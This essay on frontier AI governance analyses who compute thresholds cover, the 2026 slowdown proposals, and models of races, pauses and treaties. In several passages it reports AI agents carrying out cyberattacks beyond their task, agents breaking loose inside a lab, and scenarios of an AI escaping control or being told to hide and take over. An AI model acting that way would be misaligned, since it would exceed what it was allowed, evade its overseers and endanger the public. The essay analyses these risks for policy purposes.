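Outsiders can't be certain which developers these laws cover, because the threshold depends on training compute, which most developers keep secret. xAI clearly qualifies on published estimates. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test and have enough hardware to have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

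California's law may miss important models even from developers it covers. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, they aren't "frontier models" under the law, and Anthropic has no legal duty to publish a report on each one. Most of them probably still exceed the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

The revenue test protects small companies, but it also leaves out well-funded companies that haven't sold much yet. A startup could raise billions of dollars, train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and face only the lighter duties until its sales grew.

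Some Chinese startups are outgrowing the exemption. Z.ai's annualized revenue was about $1.8 billion in September 2026. At that rate, it would earn $600 million in the last four months of the year, enough to pass the revenue test in 2027. It is unknown whether Z.ai has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. California would also have trouble enforcing the law against a company in Beijing.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

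A fixed threshold covers more developers each year. One tied to the largest training run keeps the number steady by letting older models drop out, although those models are no less dangerous than before. Kumar and Manning warn that if governments underestimate the growth under a fixed threshold, they may have too few staff to enforce their rules or may burden far more companies than they intended.

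Better training methods make both kinds of threshold less reliable. Suppose the largest training run takes 100 units of compute today, and a law covers models above 10 units. The largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess:

| Time | Compute needed to match today's best model | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
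|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| In 1 year | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| In 2 years | 1 | 10 | About 200 |

After a year, a model as capable as today's best would be right at the fixed threshold and well below the relative one. After two years, it would be well below both. However, estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. If they improved only twofold a year, the fixed threshold would cover such models for a little over three years and the relative one for about one.

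A fixed threshold can therefore be both too broad and too narrow. It covers more and more large models that are ordinary for their time, but misses small models that can do what only the leading developers' models could do a few years earlier.

The Commission can change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But raising a threshold to keep the workload manageable exempts more of the capable models, while lowering it to cover efficient models also covers more developers.

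Testing what models can do would address the problem more directly, but it is harder to administer. A developer can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do, someone has to choose the tests, and a model may do better once users give it better tools.

### The 2026 slowdown proposals

The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The request is meant to make a later slowdown possible. It names no developers and sets no threshold, so it would not directly restrict any developer.

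The letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Most of the well-known signatories work for the leading American companies, but SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also lists staff from smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and the London-based Inherent Laboratories. An international effort could include Chinese developers. OpenAI said it hoped to work on the tools with other labs and "the open-source community" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

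On September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei was convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competitors that agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. Chinese developers would join only in the third step, through talks between governments.

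*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the general direction. With Anthropic, that makes four of the five developers with the most computing power, all but Meta. At the end of 2025, the four used about 84% of the five's combined computing power and roughly a third of the world's. However, publicly backing a slowdown is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to a particular limit.

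Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House accord of September 29. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development or create legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino reported. Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are absent from it. Amazon's absence matters because it published the best American open-weight model in December.

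In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei proposed turning the slowdown into law. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

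Amodei's September essay suggested setting the pace either by limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or by blocking models that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer. It would also avoid the problems with compute thresholds, if a qualified agency could test the models well enough.

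Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan would apply to all frontier AI companies. However, an American law can't stop a training run in China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants safety talks with China, combined with export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Amodei supports, and summarizes the argument that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

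The best Chinese developer was only a few months behind in late 2026, so the lead isn't long compared with a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model. Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, so progress would not stop completely. But how much it slows depends on how much of the research AI does, and Amodei proposed the wait because AI is doing a growing share.

Open-weight developers are harder to cover. In July, Anthropic did not sign a rival open letter supporting open weights. According to Willison, it said in its own statement that it had never advocated banning open weights but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. A law that blocked unsafe models by capability would presumably apply to Amazon as well as to closed developers. It would not affect copies of Chinese models that Americans have already downloaded, and stopping new downloads would take a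 separate rule.

Other leaders made related proposals the day Amodei's essay came out. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Such a pact would cover Chinese developers if China joined.

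None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing an AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature.

### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

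If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in September, but 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Sacks is therefore right that the same rule burdens a small developer more. But this is a reason to exempt small developers, as California and New York do from their heavier duties, and Amodei's proposal targets frontier companies. The objection would be stronger if the law used a fixed capability threshold. Small models have been catching up with older frontier models in about a year, so the threshold would eventually apply to them too.

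VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their guardrails. The exemption that protects newcomers from the cost of regulation can also leave these models unregulated.

A related criticism is that slowing the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reported for NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Whether it would depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders did, followers could catch up more easily. A limit on everyone's computing power would be much more likely to preserve the leaders' advantage, because newcomers could never build up as much computing power as the leaders already have. A capability threshold would let followers reach the leaders' level, but only the companies with the largest safety teams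 might be able to get permission to exceed it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and does not object to slowing down. Karpf objects to Amodei's role because it lets the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the rules.

Amodei's November plan partly meets Karpf's objection, because it would give the decisions to Congress and a government agency. Amodei says only a law can ensure that every company complies. In his September essay, he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and responds that the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit.

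Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. According to Parekh's earlier article, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), it adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models in September. Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. This fits the claim that companies won't slow down much on their own, but it also means Anthropic has not yet shown that it would accept the full wait.

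Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and doesn't want compliance with the law to protect AI companies from lawsuits. This is better evidence against the charge of capture, because a company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic could still gain an advantage, since a company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its competitors. The effect on competition will depend on details such as the exemptions and the cost of testing.

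| Instrument and status in late 2026 | Developers covered | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | Those offering a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU; at most 12 on mid-2025 estimates | Efficient models below the threshold, unless the Commission designates them; models offered only elsewhere |
| EU code of practice: voluntary | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral; xAI for safety only | Meta and all Chinese developers, as of August 2025 |
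| California's SB 53: in force | Those with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; xAI, Anthropic and probably OpenAI, Google and Meta | Strong models below 10²⁶ FLOP; most Chinese developers in practice |
| New York's RAISE Act: starts January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California |
| *Pacing the Frontier*: open letter | None directly | Sets no limits on any developer |
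| Amodei's September call: voluntary | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, through their leaders' support | Meta; Chinese developers, unless their government agrees |
| White House accord: voluntary | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Amazon, Microsoft and all foreign developers |
| Amodei's November plan: proposed law | All frontier companies within reach of American law | Training in China; weights that people have already downloaded |

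## When would correcting only the leading developers be enough?

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all stopped or fixed whatever was dangerous in their work. That would be enough to prevent a catastrophe only if four things were true:

1. Only the leading developers can build the dangerous system.
2. Governments, or the companies themselves, can correct every one of them.
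3. Followers will not reach the same level before people have protection against it.
4. The correction lasts as long as the danger does.

Followers have usually reached the leaders' old level within about a year, so even if only the leaders can build a dangerous system at first, others will probably be able to build one later. Whether correcting only the leaders is enough therefore depends largely on what people can do in the meantime. It also depends on the kind of harm, because a single uncorrected developer is enough to cause some harms but hardly matters for others.

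### How individual efforts combine

Economists have studied this difference in the supply of public goods, which benefit everyone once someone provides them. They usually assume that society gets the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives. Society gets only as much as the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule, and as much as the largest under a best-shot rule.

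In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three cases with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, defending the city is a total-effort problem. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, it is a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot problem.

Suppose five AI developers each have a safety effort of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and correction raises four of them to 0.9. The best shot rises to 0.9 and the average to 0.82, but the weakest link stays at 0.5. Correcting four developers is therefore nearly as good as correcting all five if safety depends on the best shot or the average, but it doesn't help if safety depends on the weakest link.

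The main AI dangers fit different cases:

| Danger | How efforts combine | Who needs correction |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system at the frontier escapes human control | Weakest link, if one such system is enough | Everyone able to build it, which at first may mean only the leaders |
| Someone uses a model to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure | Weakest link | Everyone who holds a capable enough model |
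| Many systems together cause harm, such as mass unemployment | Total effort | Mainly the developers with the most customers |

Correcting the leading developers would most reduce the harm that many systems cause together, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly ten times as much from AI as China's six leading firms combined. It would help least with misuse, because people can already download strong models. The argument for correcting only the leaders best fits the case of a misaligned frontier system, at least until other developers catch up.

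Barrett's *Why cooperate?* adds a category called mutual restraint, for things that countries agree not to do. AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It classed the technical problem of making such AI safe as a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, since one country could solve it for everyone. But it classed not using the AI to seize power as mutual restraint. Solving the technical problem doesn't guarantee restraint, because a careless rival might not use a reliable safety method that another developer publishes.

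The kind of problem also affects how much each developer will do voluntarily. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good, because nobody can leave the work to others when the lowest contribution decides the result. He also showed that people undersupply a best-shot good more than an ordinary one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments.

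That may be encouraging for AI, but only if everyone has similar interests. Varian shows that the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its costs. Adding more parties changes nothing if they are all identical, but if they differ, a larger group is more likely to include one that cares very little. Unlike Varian's wall builders, AI developers are also tempted to keep going when their rivals stop, because they may win those rivals' customers.

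### Is the danger at the frontier or at a fixed level?

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes two kinds of target for regulation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target is the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox.

Any given level of AI performance gets cheaper to match, so Toner compares targeting a fixed level of capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

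The claim that only the leaders can build the dangerous system is therefore most plausible for a frontier danger, such as the first AI able to take over AI research completely. Even then, the claim could be wrong. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a different approach to AI might need far less computing power than today's methods. A small developer could then build such a system first.

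If the leaders build the system first, the danger may begin before release. An article in Lawfare argues that rules focused on deployment miss some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies' internal use of their own models. As an example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. A correction that only blocked a model's release would not have prevented this.

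### What are the odds of correcting every leader?

If each of *k* developers independently has a 90% chance of being corrected, the chance that all of them are corrected is 0.9ᵏ. This is 59% for the five developers with the most computing power, and 28% for the twelve that had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025.

A shared law changes the result because the developers then succeed or fail together. If the law has a 90% chance of passing and everyone obeys it, the chance of correcting them all is 90% however many there are:

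| Developers | Separate corrections | One law, full compliance | One law, 98% compliance by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 81% |
| 12 | 28% | 90% | 71% |

To reach 90% without a law, each of five developers would need a 98% chance of correction, and each of twelve would need 99%.

With five developers, the law and separate corrections would each correct 4.5 on average. But under the law, either all five change or none do. There is a 10% chance that none change, compared with one in 100,000 if the corrections are separate. For a weakest-link danger, the law is still better, because correcting four out of five is no better than correcting none. For a total-effort danger, the law has no advantage on average and a greater risk of complete failure.

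A law also has to cover every leading developer. If it covers four of the five, and the fifth is in another country and has an independent 50% chance of being corrected, the chance that all five are corrected falls to 45%.

Even without a law, real developers' decisions depend on one another. Many people who work for them say competition stops each one from slowing down alone, so each would be more likely to stop if the others did. An agreement in which each developer promises to stop on the condition that the rest do could therefore work much like a law, provided they can check on one another.

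### Why well-meaning developers may still go ahead

A developer could ignore a danger even without being greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how a group of people who all want the common good can still do something harmful.

In their model, each of *N* agents can take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. The action has a true value *V*, but each agent sees only an estimate with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action is

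1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. Although the agents are right on average, the most optimistic one decides what happens, so the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 87% with twelve.

The hydrogen bomb, an example from Bostrom and colleagues, shows that correcting only the leaders is not always enough. Until the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the design and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy.

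The result assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so twelve of them may all make the same mistakes or all avoid them. It also assumes that agents ignore the fact that going ahead means disagreeing with everyone else. An agent who takes this into account should demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly argues that it is a mistake to treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. However, the model leaves out self-interest, which would push a developer's estimate of its own product upward.

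*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often benefited society, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. This is a good reason not to require a consensus before every new release, but a weaker reason to let any one developer risk everyone's lives, because there would be no chance to learn from the mistake.

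An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) recommends deferring to existing laws and institutions where this would remove the bias. But the bias can also work in reverse. If a treaty needs every country's signature, the most pessimistic country can block it even if it would benefit everyone.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers are tempted to neglect safety to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

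The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ = 1, this gives:

| Teams | Risk at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
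| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 92% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but sometimes makes it safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. When capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win, which can lower the overall risk. For example, with μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

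Knowledge can also make the race riskier. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. This complicates plans to pace AI development, since developers would have to share information about their progress so that others could verify they had slowed down.

The model also gives a reason to think that correcting some developers could help more than it first appears. Suppose a law forces one of two fully hostile teams to take every precaution, again with μ = 1 and nobody's capability known. If the other team kept its safety level at 0.5, it would win seven times out of eight, and the risk would fall only from 50% to 44%. But because its rival is now slower, the uncorrected team can be more careful and still be likely to win. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, at which it wins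 two thirds of the time and the risk falls to 12%.

This result is probably too optimistic about real followers. It assumes that any team can make its AI safe by choosing to, but nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence. It also assumes that the race ends with the first success, so a careless developer that arrives six months later does no harm. In the unilateralist model, by contrast, correcting some agents does not improve the judgment of the others.

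### How much time would a pause buy?

If the leaders stop and the nearest followers are *L* months behind, the followers arrive after

*L*/*s* months

where *s* is now their speed as a fraction of the frontier's former pace. A lag of four months gives four months at *s* = 1 and eight months at *s* = 0.5.

Followers might slow down because they would have no new frontier models to imitate or distill. But they might also speed up, because they could rent any chips the leaders gave up, hire any researchers who left, and earn more by serving the leaders' dissatisfied customers. At *s* = 1.5, the four months shrink to less than three.

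The leaders could gain time by stopping earlier. If they stop *m* months of progress short of the dangerous level, followers reach that level (*L* + *m*)/*s* months after the leaders stop. With a four-month lag, a three-month margin and followers at half speed, that is 14 months.

Unreleased models make the calculation less certain. If release delays make the true lag six and a half months instead of the public four, followers at half speed would need 13 months instead of eight to match the leaders' unreleased models.

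But this extra time helps only if the private models are still safe. If one is already dangerous, the leaders have stopped too late and must also control how their own staff use it. Someone could also steal the weights and catch up immediately. And governments would have trouble planning for a pause if they didn't know how far ahead the private models were.

Whether a pause is long enough depends on what people need to do with it. If protection takes *P* months, followers must advance at no more than *L*/*P* of the former pace:

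| Time needed for protection | Fastest safe pace for followers, with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 100% |
| 2 years | 17% |
| 10 years | 3% |

Four months might be enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used software. Developing new vaccines and ways to make them quickly could take years, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If it takes ten years, followers would have to almost stop advancing, so correcting only the leaders would not be enough.

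### Would the correction last?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would still produce progress if an agreement limited only computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as much. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the limit after 5.7 years, since 3^5.7 is about 500. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it would take 2.7 years. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

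If the five current leaders stopped, Moonshot or another follower would take the lead after a few months. A correction that applied only to those five companies would then miss the new leader. It could last if it applied to any company that reaches the frontier, but then it would cover more than today's leaders.

Environmental treaties have tried both approaches. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) contrasts the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kyoto set limits for only the 38 wealthiest countries. More than 150 others had a reason to free ride, and the wealthy ones had no assurance that their cuts would solve the problem. Once enough countries had joined Montreal, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out, and nearly every country signed.

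An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol on ozone by selling advanced chips only to countries that take part. But Anomaly adds that the ozone treaty was much cheaper to follow, because industry had good substitutes for the banned chemicals. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, so countries would have a stronger reason to cheat.

### Could the leaders' AI protect everyone else?

If the leaders' AI could reliably defend against everyone else's, AI safety would become a best-shot problem. One or two careful developers could protect the world, and what the others did would matter much less.

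This is plausible in some fields. Toner gives the example of using a GPT-6-level model to defend against hacking by a GPT-5-level one. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes a kind of digital immune system, in which models learn what normal activity looks like, then detect and contain anything suspicious, from phishing emails to dangerous DNA designs.

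Scher and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. In some areas, possibly including biological weapons, attack may take far fewer resources than defense. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may have it at first, because finding a weakness in one system is quicker than fixing every system. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

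A defender may also be able to protect people but lack permission to do so. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) considers whether well-behaved AI could protect the world from AI that had escaped control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at most tasks.) Byrnes concludes that this might require extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone else from building AGI, and that responsible people would be reluctant to take them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which developers know how to make AI follow its owner's intentions. In that world, as more people get AI that can improve itself, one of them may eventually tell it to hide, grow stronger and take over.

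*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* recommends several layers of imperfect defenses but concludes that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. That uncertainty makes it unwise to rely only on the leaders' AI for protection.

The defense argument also conflicts with asking the leaders to stop. If they freeze their AI, followers will match it after *L*/*s* months, and the defenders will no longer have better models. They would still have more chips, so they could search for flaws on a larger scale. But the argument is stronger if the correction makes the leaders develop AI safely than if it makes them stop.

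### Buy time, stop everyone or build resilience?

Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and wants to make good use of the delay, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when experts can clearly see that a capability is coming and ends when it is widely available, so it can be longer than followers' lag behind the frontier. If a test gives six months' warning before leading developers reach a capability, and followers take another eight months, society has 14 months to prepare.

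Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through better forecasts and limited efforts to delay wide access. Governments and companies could use the time to better secure power and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. On this view, correcting only the leaders is worthwhile even though it doesn't solve the problem permanently.

Toner warns that this strategy might fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. It is meant to address misuse of AI by people, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that are smarter than humans and out of control, because people have no experience of adapting to anything like that.

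Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are mainly concerned with those systems. They think a pause has to cover every country and might have to last for decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might give a couple of years.

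Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| More than 16 H100e in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or would undermine verification | Banned |

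The limit on unmonitored chips fits the limits on training fairly well. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. But if methods improved threefold each year, a secret project of that size could do more every year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

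The treaty would let people keep using existing AI. It would still be extremely strict, because its ban on new training would start below the compute that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in 2025. Coalition members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to it in stages. They also recognize that governments could abuse the powers it would give them, but think that letting a few people control superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. If they are right about how dangerous superintelligence is and how hard it is to align, their conclusion follows from the arithmetic above, because no realistic lag is long enough. Someone who thinks alignment is easier,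 or superintelligence further away, has much less reason to accept the agreement's drawbacks.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that picture of superintelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures based on the idea that superintelligence is hard to control would make things much worse. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

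*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation works partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Open-weight models are at most a few months behind the leading models. To stop the spread, governments would have to control which models companies may release and what research people may publish. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the effort.

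The internet's history partly supports them. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and people responded with better software, faster fixes and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than humans have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological attacks, people can also intervene at later steps, such as when an attacker tries to buy materials and equipment.

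Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Toner partly in emphasis. They agree that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and Toner also wants large investments in resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

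Resilience also has weak links. A hospital with outdated software stays vulnerable even if the big technology companies protect themselves well, and Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals and power grids among the most vulnerable places. They also admit that resilience needs sustained work by many agencies and companies, and that the American government has a poor record of organizing it. The time gained by correcting the leaders is therefore most useful if someone has already funded this work and decided who will do it.
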